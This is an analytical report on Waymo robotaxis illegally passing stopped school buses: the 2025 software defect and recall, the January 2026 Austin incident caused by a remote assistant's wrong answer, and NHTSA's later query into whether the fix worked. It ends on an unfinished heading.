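| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly | |
| 22 September | Field monitoring picks up what Waymo later calls the first known event | A bystander films a Waymo driving round a school bus in Atlanta |
| October | Engineers study a rise in cars passing school buses, find the cause and develop a fix | NHTSA opens its inquiry on 17 October, after a media report |
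| 29–30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides on 30 October to send out a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule | The Austin district writes to Waymo on 29 October about 12 violations |
| 5 November | The rollout of the hotfix begins | Austin receives a letter about "certain software updates" |
| 14 November | Some cars may still lack the hotfix | Cameras record the last of 19 violations in Austin |
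| 17 November | The rollout ends | |
| 20–24 November | Waymo asks to meet the district's leaders | The district asks Waymo to stop driving at school times, and NHTSA asks about a recall |
| 2–3 December | The Safety Board decides on 2 December to conduct a recall | NHTSA sends a detailed information request on 3 December |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | |

Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after the first known event and finished updating its cars 18 days later. This is fast for a car recall, but slower than the one day Waymo took in April 2026 to restrict where its cars could drive.

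The gradual rollout also caused a misunderstanding with Austin. In the letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) told Waymo that five violations had occurred since its letter of 5 November and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But Waymo had only begun the rollout on 5 November, and the last of these violations came three days before it finished. Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The district had no way to know this, and Waymo could have prevented the confusion by saying when it expected to finish.

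NHTSA learned of the letter within days. On 24 November the director of its defects office asked Waymo, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later. It might have done so without the inquiry, though it took far longer to act on the gates and chains.

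### Who could see the problem

Waymo was by far the best placed to spot these incidents, because its field monitoring could find cars that passed a bus with no camera or witness nearby. On 22 September it detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Nobody issued a citation. It is less clear how soon Waymo understood what it had found. In its report, Waymo says only that the event "would subsequently be determined" to be the first, which could mean days or weeks later.

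Local television coverage led to most of the outside scrutiny, although it was based on one incident and no data from the car. A woman filmed the Atlanta incident on a Monday afternoon, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the Atlanta station WXIA aired video that month of a Waymo driving around a school bus.

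The Atlanta incident and Waymo's first known event both happened on 22 September, but they were probably separate. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA links them in these documents, and the descriptions don't match well. The car in Waymo's first event slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA describes a car that came out of a side street to the right of the bus, stopped, then drove across the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. Waymo told the Austin station KXAN, whose reporting NewsNation carried, that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If the car could not detect the signals, this was a different failure from the one in the recall. If the two events were separate, Waymo's chronology omits the incident that started the federal inquiry.

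The cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the most cases. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have them. The cameras film vehicles that pass an extended stop arm, and the registered owner, which for a Waymo car is Waymo, gets a citation in the post.

The district did not spot the pattern at first. Only 19 of the more than 6,700 citations it had mailed since August were for Waymo, and bus drivers had not reported the violations. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said officers found the violations when they reviewed footage. The Atlanta incident had prompted the review.

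The videos gave the district details that a count of violations would not. On 14 November, a Waymo on South First Street stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road. Children were visible in six of the videos KXAN reviewed. Waymo responded that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. The cameras could not show which release each car was running, or how many other Waymos had waited properly.

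Austin's high count of violations partly reflects its use of cameras. Not every school system has them, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) points out, and a district without them would have detected far fewer violations. In Atlanta, a police officer who saw a driverless car break traffic law could only write a report, because the courts could not process a traffic citation for it. The police could still mail notices to the company, and had sent Waymo six, each with a $1,000 fine, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

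NHTSA started with only the media report, but it could demand Waymo's records. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which software and hardware version each incident involved, and how Waymo first learned of it. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users, with a brief explanation of the decision.

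These records are suited to checking Waymo's explanation. If the August release was the main cause, violations per encounter should rise sharply as the release reaches the fleet. The predictions should also show a bus, or some other priority vehicle, that the car appeared to be blocking. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to answer.

### Violations that the recall does not explain

The recall accounts for only some of the reported violations. The 19 in Austin began with the school year, and the district filmed them between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The first came weeks before Waymo deployed the release broadly. Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May, bringing the total for the two cities to 25, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect. Some of the others may have involved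 cars that received the release early, but a car that passed a bus in the spring or early summer cannot have been running software dated 20 August. Waymo's report also refers to "increased rates" of passing, which implies that its cars were passing buses before the release.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman makes the stronger objection that the explanation doesn't fit many of the videos. In many, the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. When a car did stop and then drive on, it generally wasn't moving aside to unblock the bus. Some cars passed the first stop arm on the bus, then halted abruptly beside the bus before passing the second arm. This looks more like late detection of the signals than making way for the bus.

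Waymo's definition of the defect includes cars that were still "stopping", which would cover some of these cases, though not a car that never slowed. Waymo's public statements were also more cautious than the recall's simple explanation might suggest. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports the company's position that a software issue had "contributed to" the incidents. The hotfix also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

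Waymo cars probably passed school buses illegally for several reasons. In one later case, on 12 January 2026, a car passed a bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Koopman speculates that the underlying cause was a move to end-to-end machine learning, a single-network approach that Waymo criticises. Waymo describes a separate feature and a separate prediction method, which does not obviously support this explanation, but the company has published too little to rule it out.

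### Austin asks Waymo to stop driving at school times

In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. The pause would last until Waymo had made more thorough software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district wanted an answer the same day.

Waymo refused. Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". Waymo said the update had meaningfully improved its cars' performance and that they were now better than human drivers in these situations. It also pointed out that nobody had been hurt and that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers did.

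The case for a pause was much stronger from late October to 17 November, when Waymo's engineers knew about the defect and many of the cars still had it. By 20 November every affected car had the hotfix, so a pause made sense only if the fix was inadequate. NHTSA later said that most of the incidents had occurred after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

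The pedestrian figure is good news, but it doesn't address the district's complaint because it covers all of Waymo's driving, very little of which involves school buses. Most of the miles behind such figures also came from older software, as Koopman argues. A new release can make a fleet with an excellent record worse at one particular thing, which is what Waymo says happened in August.

The relevant comparison is with human drivers at school buses, but Waymo gave no figures for it, although its Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before deciding on the recall. Koopman roughly estimated both rates. By mid-January the district had recorded 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 Waymos, or 12 for every 100 cars, and he put the figure for human drivers at about 1%.

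Koopman's estimate probably exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. Two million miles a week across 3,067 Waymos is about 650 miles each, perhaps three times what an ordinary American car covers. If a Waymo also meets three times as many school buses, the gap shrinks from about twelvefold to fourfold, which is still a poor result for Waymo. But most of the 24 violations came before the hotfix was fully in place, so the estimate can't show whether Waymo was right about its cars' performance afterwards.

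The number of school bus encounters would be a better basis for judging how rare violations are than the number of cars or miles. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). Even at 2,000 encounters a week, violations would be rare. However, he did not say how many of those buses had their stop arms out, and the number of known violations depends heavily on which buses have cameras.

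Another of the district's comparisons was less favourable to Waymo. Pickford said that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. A citation to a Waymo has no such effect unless the company changes the software. Treating 200 cars as one driver is a little unfair, but it is nearly accurate here because the cars share software. A fault puts every car at risk of repeating the mistake, and a good repair helps them all.

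Vishay Nihalani, a product director at Waymo, told ABC News that people should not expect perfection, according to Good Morning America. He also conceded a good part of the district's argument, saying of the Austin incidents that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars needed to follow the rules.

In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot for four hours of tests with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it was still working on how its cars recognise the signals. The session was too short to show that a rare failure no longer occurred, because even if each car had approached a bus once a minute, there would have been only 480 trials.

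Waymo also had options between driving as normal and stopping for eight hours a day. Koopman suggested putting safety drivers back in the cars near school buses, or keeping the cars away from bus stops at the scheduled times, which school districts publish. As far as he knew, Waymo did neither.

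## Austin, January 2026: reconstructing one decision made by a car and a remote worker

On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a repair meant to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. On 12 January 2026, another of its cars illegally passed one in Austin. The car had stopped for the bus but drove on after a remote-assistance agent in Michigan gave it a wrong answer. To explain the mistake, investigators have to reconstruct how the car's software and the agent together made the decision.

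### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB published a preliminary account on 3 March and warned that it could change. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were strobing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no divider.

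A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way in the left eastbound through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Its ADS sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and there was no crash.

Five other vehicles passed the bus. Three used the lane beside it after the Waymo had stopped, one went by on the Waymo's right before the agent answered, and one followed the Waymo. Until the agent answered, the Waymo was doing better than the drivers around it because it had stopped for the bus.

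The NTSB has not yet said what caused the mistake. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing on 20 April, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The agency is also investigating an incident two days after this one, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a third, from 25 March. The January event may be unrelated to the defect behind the 2025 recall, in which the software prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped.

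### Saving the data before anyone deletes them

The information request about school buses that NHTSA sent Waymo on 3 December 2025, 40 days before the event, is a good list of what an investigator would need. NHTSA asked for the criteria that either the ADS or remote assistance uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. Waymo's answer was due on 20 January, eight days after one of its cars did that. NHTSA asked Waymo to list incidents only up to the date of the letter, so the January event was not included, but the same questions apply.

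An investigator's first job is to preserve the data. Crash-reporting rules didn't help here because there was no crash. In its letter, NHTSA asks for video from at least 30 seconds before a possible traffic violation until at least 30 seconds after it. That is enough for a car that never stops. But if a car waits at the bus for a minute and then drives off, the violation arguably begins when it moves, and video that starts 30 seconds earlier would leave out the approach and the stop. For the Austin event, the recording should start before the sensors could detect the bus.

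The public record shows that the bus had several external cameras, including ones that film cars passing the stop arms, so good outside footage exists. What Waymo kept is not public. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo did not say how long it keeps its remote assistance logs or whether they include a recording of the agent's screen. Among other companies, Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the assistance software and links the session to that person's user ID, while Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it logs everything its assistants enter. A log of entries alone would show that someone clicked "No" but not what the person was looking at.

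### Which software, which map, which question?

The next step is to identify the car's configuration, but the software release it was running is not public. The NTSB describes the car as a 2024 Jaguar I-Pace with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, which fits all 3,067 cars in the December recall, both before and after the repair. This car presumably had the repair, but Waymo may have sent out other releases in the following eight weeks.

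In its letter, NHTSA asks for the exact ADS version at each incident. It also asks for every relevant design change since March 2020, with the versions before and after and the vehicles that received it, and for any change planned in the next 120 days. An investigator could use these answers to work out whether a car's behaviour was new.

The letter is weaker on remote assistance. It asks how Waymo designs and changes the remote-assistance interface, which is an unusually good question, but not which version the agent had at each incident. For the Austin event, that version could matter as much as the driving software. Waymo might have introduced the question about active signals the week before, reworded it, or started sending it to agents who had previously handled other requests. Any of these would change how the fleet behaved around school buses without any new code in the cars.

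### Putting three clocks in order

The car, the remote desk and the bus cameras recorded the incident using separate clocks. Investigators can't be sure of the order of events unless they align those clocks.

The public accounts differ on when the car contacted remote assistance. The NTSB writes that three vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo stopped, and that the ADS contacted remote assistance "once stopped". This leaves open whether the request came before, while or after those vehicles passed. The trade publication School Bus Fleet puts the request after several vehicles had passed. The three vehicles were in the lane between the Waymo and the bus, so they could have blocked the Waymo's cameras. This might help to explain the agent's answer if they passed while the agent was looking, but if they had already gone, the agent probably had a clearer view.

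To align two clocks, investigators look for an event in both recordings. The moment the Waymo moved off should be in the car's log and on the bus's video. The agent's answer should be recorded both when it left the remote desk and when it reached the car, and the usual delay of about 150 milliseconds gives a rough check on the gap between those times. A bus camera's clock may easily be several seconds out, enough to reverse the apparent order of the fourth passing car and the agent's answer.

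The NTSB's account gives the order of some events and one approximate time, but not the times of the stop, the request, the answer or the moment the car drove on. For driverless cars, NHTSA's letter also leaves a gap, because the agency requested the time of the agent's being contacted but not the time of the reply. (For cars with a human supervisor on board, it requested the full extent of the interaction.) Without both times, nobody can tell how long the agent took to study the scene and answer.

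### What the ADS had detected

The ADS's question shows that the software had identified the vehicle as at least possibly a school bus, and stopping was the correct response. But the question doesn't show whether any uncertainty was about the bus, the lights or the stop arms. There may have been no uncertainty, since Waymo's cars sometimes send questions when they could proceed without help.

Investigators need the car's intermediate outputs for each moment of the wait, including the state it had assigned to the lights and arms. NHTSA wanted the planned paths and predictions synchronised with the video, so that a viewer could see, for example, that the plan changed from "stay" to "go" a fifth of a second after the agent's answer arrived. If the plan had changed before then, the agent's mistake could not have caused the change.

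None of this is public for 12 January, and it may never be. Waymo can ask NHTSA to keep its responses confidential, and the public would then get a redacted version. The NTSB usually opens a public docket of evidence near the end of an investigation, and that docket is probably the best chance of seeing the car's outputs.

### What the agent saw

The agent's answer was ambiguous because the logged question combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A person who thought it was some other kind of bus would answer "No", and so would a person who recognised the school bus but thought its lights were off. An investigator could not tell from the log whether the agent had failed to recognise the vehicle or failed to see that its lights were on.

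The word "active" is also ambiguous. School buses commonly show amber lights before they stop and red lights while children board, and an agent might have taken "active" to mean only one of these, depending on their training. On 12 January the red lights and both arms were active, so the right answer was "Yes" on any sensible reading, but an ambiguous question makes a hurried mistake more likely.

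The lights were strobing, so a still image sent to the agent could catch them between flashes, and a choppy video could do so several times in a row. The stop arms should still have been visible unless another car blocked them or the image was small. Investigators would want to see the exact frames the agent received and know the camera angle, the resolution and whether the agent could zoom in. They should also find out whether the screen showed the software's guess, which can sway a person, and whether it had a "can't tell" button. Zoox describes a tool that shows its assistants what the ADS detects and its planned actions. Waymo has published videos of its tool, but the screen from this event is not public.

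*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, raises two other possible explanations: a slow connection and an agent without an American driving licence. Both look unlikely. The bus was standing still, so a picture 150 milliseconds old would have shown nearly the same scene as a live one. A frozen picture from before the arms came out could have misled the agent, but that is a different fault from ordinary delay. The Waymo agents who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this agent worked in Michigan. Much of the public argument has been about overseas staff, but an agent at an American centre made the mistake that the NTSB is investigating.

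### Running the decision again

With the data in order, engineers can test causes by resimulation. They load the release and map that the car had, feed in the logged sensor data and the agent's answer, and check that the software drives off as it did on the day. Then they change one thing and run it again. For this event, the most useful reruns would be these:

| The one change | If the simulated car now stays | If it still drives on |
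|---|---|---|
| The agent answers "Yes" | The wrong answer was necessary for the violation | The software would have passed the bus whatever the agent said |
| No answer arrives | The software was holding the car until it had help | The software was about to drive on by itself |
| The detector reports the stop arms with certainty | Weak detection left the decision to the agent | The software ranks an agent's answer above its own detection |
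| The four cars that passed first are absent | The software took other drivers' conduct as a clue | Their conduct did not sway the software, though they may have blocked the agent's view |
| The previous release runs instead | Something in the newer release contributed | The behaviour is older than the latest release |

Nobody has published reruns of the January event. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for every simulation and analysis of its cars' behaviour around school buses, including drafts, so the agency has a way to request reruns. It did not ask for the software or the raw logs in a form that NHTSA could run. Waymo would therefore choose the reruns, perform them and describe the results. This may be unavoidable, since hardly anyone else has the computers and expertise, but the agency could specify the changes it wants tested.

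The first obstacle is that a rerun may not match the event. A driving computer runs many calculations in parallel, and tiny differences in their timing or rounding can alter the result, though this usually matters only when the software is almost evenly balanced between staying and going. Engineers should therefore run each version many times. Suppose the unchanged version drives off in 97 of 100 runs, and the version with "Yes" drives off in none. That would be strong evidence that the answer mattered, but it would not show that a correct answer always keeps the car in place, because a version that drives off 3% of the time would still stay put in all 100 runs about one time in 20. If the unchanged version drove off in only 55 of 100 runs, investigators would instead have learned that the outcome was close to a coin toss, which is rather worrying.

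The other road users are a bigger problem, because in a plain replay they cannot react. If the simulated Waymo stays put, the car that followed it past the bus will still set off at the recorded moment, and will drive into the Waymo if it was directly behind it in the same lane. That collision is an obvious artefact of the replay, but subtler ones are easy to miss. A real driver stuck behind a stationary Waymo might have sounded the horn, waited or changed lanes, and any of these could have changed what the Waymo did next.

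The sensor data have a similar problem, because the car's cameras recorded the street only from the path the car took. If the simulated car takes a different path, engineers must generate images of what it would have seen. Those images may be slightly wrong in the details that matter, such as the glow of a flashing lamp.

The Austin event is one of the easier ones to rerun. The Waymo was stationary when the remote worker's answer came, so the logged images remain valid up to the decision investigators care about, which is whether the car moved or stayed. They need to simulate other drivers realistically only if they want to know what would have happened afterwards. A near miss at 40 mph would be much harder to reconstruct, because each small change of speed alters everyone else's choices.

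No one can rerun the agent's decision. Asking the agent to explain it is worthwhile, but memory is unreliable, and by then the agent knows the answer was wrong. A better test is to send the same images and question to other qualified agents, mixed in with their ordinary work so they don't know they are being tested. Waymo already trains its staff on playback of real events, so this should be practical. If 12 out of 20 agents also answered "No", blaming the one in Novi would be unreasonable. If none did, an individual lapse would look more likely, though 20 correct answers would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Waymo could then give another 20 agents two separate questions, one about the bus and one about its signals, and see whether they did better.

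### Why a complete log may not contain a reason

Even if Waymo kept every record and the reruns worked perfectly, investigators might be unable to explain why the software needed help with a school bus in clear daylight.

If an engineer had written the rule "stop when the stop arm is out", an investigator could check whether the software applied it and, if it didn't, find the condition that failed. A trained network instead turns images into an output, such as an 80% score for "signals active", using millions of numbers adjusted during training. The car can log the score and all of those numbers, but none of them is labelled with a reason, such as "the low sun behind the bus" or "this bus has an unusual lamp", because the network doesn't produce its reasons as a separate item that the car could record.

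Waymo's system includes a vision-language model, and models of that type can describe a scene and give a reason for a manoeuvre. However, a model can learn to write explanations that people find convincing but that don't describe the calculation that moved the car. "I proceeded because the bus's signals were inactive" would be a plausible account of 12 January, but the model would probably write the same sentence if the real cause had been the four other cars driving past.

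Human engineers have the same weakness. In its letter, NHTSA asks for extra views of the software's perception and planning where the video doesn't explain a decision, but whoever writes the explanation already knows the outcome and will look for steps that lead to it. Waymo's account of the 2025 defect was clear and believable, but it did not seem to fit many of the Austin videos.

Engineers can test an explanation by using it to make a prediction. If the software had low confidence in the signals because the lamps were between flashes, its confidence should rise when they rerun the scene with the lamps lit in every frame. If the cause was the angle of the stop arm, changing the angle should affect its confidence and changing the lamps should not. An explanation that passes several such tests deserves some trust, but sounding plausible is not enough.

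Supporters of Waymo's kind of design can reasonably reply that investigators need to know what went wrong, at which stage, and what would have prevented it, but rarely what every number in a network did. Investigators can use intermediate outputs to find the stage, and controlled reruns to show that the car would have stayed if the agent had answered "Yes". That makes the agent's answer a cause in the ordinary sense. Similarly, an accident investigator can establish that a brake hose failed without fully explaining the chemistry of rubber.

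This reply is mostly right about the Austin event. The car's decision involved a question in plain English and a one-word answer, which are far easier to read than most of what happens inside the software. Reruns should show how much the answer mattered. The reply is weaker on what to do next. If investigators can't tell why the network was uncertain about this bus, they can't tell which other buses will cause the same uncertainty, and would have to test examples one at a time. They would also have to assume that the reconstructed outputs are the ones the planner used, even though Waymo's networks also pass each other information that people can't read.

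### How the ADS should weigh a person's answer

Waymo's main assurance about bad advice is that the car can reject it, and McNamara says Waymo validates this in every release cycle. This is reassuring for suggested paths, because the car can check a path against what its sensors detect.

An answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the car may be unable to determine the answer itself. It can reject "No" only on the basis of its own detection of the signals. So the protection against wrong advice is likely to be weakest when the car most needs the advice.

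A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose the software thinks there is a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. The odds in favour of active signals are nine to one before the answer. A "No" is 99 times likelier if the signals are off than if they are on, so the odds fall to nine in 99, or one to 11. The chance that the signals are active is now about 8%. If agents are right only 95% of the time, it is about 32%. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo publishes neither its software's confidence nor its agents' accuracy.)

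Software that simply chose the more likely option would drive on in both cases. This would be a poor policy, because waiting another 20 seconds makes almost no difference to an empty car, while driving past a school bus as children board could kill one of them. The car could be programmed to check with a second agent when the first agent's answer contradicts its own classification, or to wait for the arms to go in before passing anything that might be a school bus with its arms out. The public record does not show whether Waymo had either safeguard in January, or what the software's confidence score was before it contacted the agent.

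### Who is responsible for the wrong answer?

The agent gave a wrong answer to a question about a bus with flashing lights. If the picture was clear, the question familiar and the agent distracted, that was a serious mistake, and it could be fair to blame the agent. Waymo says it decertifies agents instantly for mistakes and requires remedial training before they return. That protects the public from careless agents, but it could also make agents reluctant to report their own errors, which are among the best clues to a bad question. Aurora has a policy against retaliation for staff who report safety concerns.

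Other people made choices that could have contributed. Someone at Waymo wrote a two-part question, someone designed the screen, and someone decided what training agents needed before answering questions about school buses. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, and measuring handling time may encourage haste, although Waymo doesn't say how it weighs the two. The engineers who wrote the driving software decided how much an agent's answer should count. All of these people worked for Waymo or its contractors, and Waymo managers approved the whole arrangement.

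Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, uses this event to argue against the industry's position that remote assistants have no safety role. He argues that anyone whose input affects what the vehicle does is involved in its safety, whether or not the standards call that person a driver. He compares remote assistance to surgery with a partly automated robot. If a remote operator gave the robot dangerous input and a patient was hurt, few people would hold only the robot's software responsible. A person who phones a friend for advice is still accountable for how they use it, but a machine can't be accountable, so when a remote assistant advises a machine, there may be no one who is held responsible. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, warns that the designer and the operator might both escape responsibility.

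He proposes that if a human driver would be accountable for the same conduct, the assistant and the employer should be too, but only to the degree that they avoidably contributed to the harm. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* replaces the choice between "driver" and "assistant" with six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. The Novi agent seems to have been a decision-maker, someone who casts a vote on what the system does. Agents at the same centre also act as responders. After the Santa Monica collision later that month, an agent in Novi called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

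Waymo counters that the ADS is always in charge of the driving. If so, the ADS decided to pass the bus, and Waymo designed the ADS. If the agent's answer determined what the car did, Waymo still hired or contracted the agent and wrote the question. Either way, most of the responsibility falls on Waymo, unless the agent did something that no reasonable training or design could have prevented. The reconstruction is therefore more useful for deciding what Waymo should fix than for deciding whether it is responsible.

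The Austin event wasn't the first of its kind. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier case in which a Waymo entered a junction on a remote operator's command while a moped rider had a green light. The rider fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported. These two cases show that the car's ability to reject bad advice isn't always enough, though Waymo's claim that it can do so may well be true most of the time.

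### What is now public about remote assistance

Waymo's letter lists one site in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different cities in the Philippines. About half of its agents work in the United States, including the entire Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and other complicated cases. Agents in the Philippines must hold a valid local licence, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. Waymo trains them on American road rules. Every three months, it randomly tests 45% of all its agents for drugs and alcohol.

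Waymo's figure of about 70 agents on duty dates from February, when the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that it was providing more than half a million by November. Waymo had said that requests for help would not rise in proportion to mileage, because the cars needed help less often as the software improved. It may therefore have needed few extra agents, although it also needs enough agents to handle sudden surges in requests, such as the one during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

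All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars request help. They disclosed more about delays, reporting one-way averages between 100 and 300 milliseconds. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, which makes them drivers under almost any definition. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote work of this kind, including who may do it or how much delay is safe. California has training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox says it follows. According to his office, Markey has promised legislation on where remote staff work, their qualifications, delays and reporting.

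In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. It spent several days at one of the sites, examined the training and checked whether the work counted as assistance or remote driving. It confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice, but by Waymo's description the audit covered policies and processes, not how often agents gave the right answer.

That accuracy rate would be more useful to regulators than most of the information the companies have released. Suppose Waymo's cars met 2,000 school buses a week, asked for help with a tenth of them and got wrong answers to 1% of those requests. If the cars always followed the answers and half of the wrong ones were a mistaken "No", Waymo's cars would illegally pass about one bus a week from this cause alone, however good their driving software was. Waymo already measures whether its agents answer correctly,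 so it could tell NHTSA the rate for each type of question.

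## November 2026: checking whether the school bus repair worked

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished its school bus repair, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to check whether the repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. That is nearly three-quarters of the fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). The query replaces the October 2025 investigation, which NHTSA closed. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

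NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the repair. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Both statements can be true, but they don't show whether the repair worked because neither includes the number of stopped school buses the cars met.

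### The counts that NHTSA withheld

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes the agency's opening document. NHTSA wrote that it had found "a large number of reported incidents", of which "a majority" came after the repair date. In a table of incidents by source, NHTSA lists eight traffic citations from the Austin school district under "other" and marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. The manufacturer's count presumably covers incidents Waymo itself reported, and anyone who knew the total could calculate the manufacturer's count by subtraction.

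The equivalent table from October 2025 was completely public, though there was less to withhold. It listed a single incident, which NHTSA had taken from the news.

So the public knows that a majority came after the repair, but doesn't know the total. The total seems unlikely to help a competitor. NHTSA could publish it and still protect video and software details, which Waymo has better reasons to keep secret.

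Austin's own records don't supply the missing information. The school district counted 19 violations up to 14 November 2025 and 24 by mid-January 2026. Only about five of the 24 came after the repair was complete, including at least three by mid-December (The Washington Times, 2025). *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) wrongly places all 19 after the update. If most of NHTSA's incidents came after the repair, the agency probably knows of many that the district had not counted by January, whether from later months, other cities or Waymo's own logs.

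### Why a majority after the repair proves little

A recall query is a set of questions, and NHTSA can close one without further action. Wilson lists more software changes, a wider recall and operating restrictions as possible results if the agency concludes that the repair fell short.

The larger number of school weeks after the repair could by itself explain why most of the violations came after it. Austin's schools had been open for about 13 weeks when Waymo finished the repair, and they were open for roughly another 35, excluding holidays, before the query began. If the repair had halved the number of violations per school week, about 57% of them would still have come after it, assuming that NHTSA counted incidents right up to November 2026.

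Waymo's cars were also driving more. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and Waymo reported four million in February 2026. The number of recalled systems rose too, from 3,067 in December to 3,871 in a June recall listed in *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). If weekly violations had stayed the same while mileage doubled, the rate per mile would have halved.

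However, Waymo's statement about citations weakens the calendar argument. If the violations stopped in March along with the citations, all the violations after the repair happened within 12 to 15 school weeks, about as long as the period before it. If those were the majority of all violations, the weekly number hardly fell. Violations per mile could still have fallen if the cars were driving more, but whatever ended the violations would have arrived around March, not in November.

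### The old fault, a new fault or a better search

If the original fault survived the repair, investigators should be able to find it in the cars' logs. In the 2025 defect, the software decided that a waiting car was blocking a priority vehicle and moved the car. Investigators would look for that decision in each later event. Waymo's repair was meant to keep the car stopped for a school bus with its signals on, which presumably works only when the software detects that the signals are on. If the software misread them, the car could still pull away for the old reason, even with the repair working as intended.

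The software versions would also help explain any violations after the repair. If violations stopped in late November and returned with a particular release in January, that release may have undone the repair. If they continued at a steady rate through several releases, the repair was probably incomplete or aimed at the wrong cause.

Violations that look the same on a bus's cameras can have different causes. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped and then drove on too early, as in the recall, but it did so after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Only the record of that exchange distinguishes this violation from those covered by the recall. If a car never slowed at all, late detection of the bus would be a better explanation than either cause.

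Some of these other causes may predate the August release, as the first Atlanta incidents did. Fully repairing the August fault would therefore have returned the fleet to its earlier rate of violations, not to zero.

Waymo's legal obligations depend on the cause. If the old fault survived, the recall was inadequate and Waymo may have to repair the cars again. If the cause is new, the recall may have been adequate, but the new fault may need its own recall. A child crossing the road is in the same danger either way, so NHTSA is right to examine the causes as well as the repair.

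People may also have become better at finding violations. After the Atlanta video, school districts had more reason to review their footage, and by October 2025 Waymo's engineers knew what pattern to search for in their logs. The engineers could estimate the effect of better detection by running their current search on logs from before the repair. If it finds many violations that nobody noticed at the time, the earlier count was too low.

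NHTSA's definitions could also inflate the count. Its December 2025 request covered cars that passed a bus as its stop arm was starting to extend, and any allegation that Waymo knew about. It also told Waymo to count each report separately, even when several described the same incident. These rules make sense for an investigator trying not to miss anything. But if NHTSA used them for its latest count, some of the incidents may not have been violations, and others may have been counted twice.

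### A worked example with invented numbers

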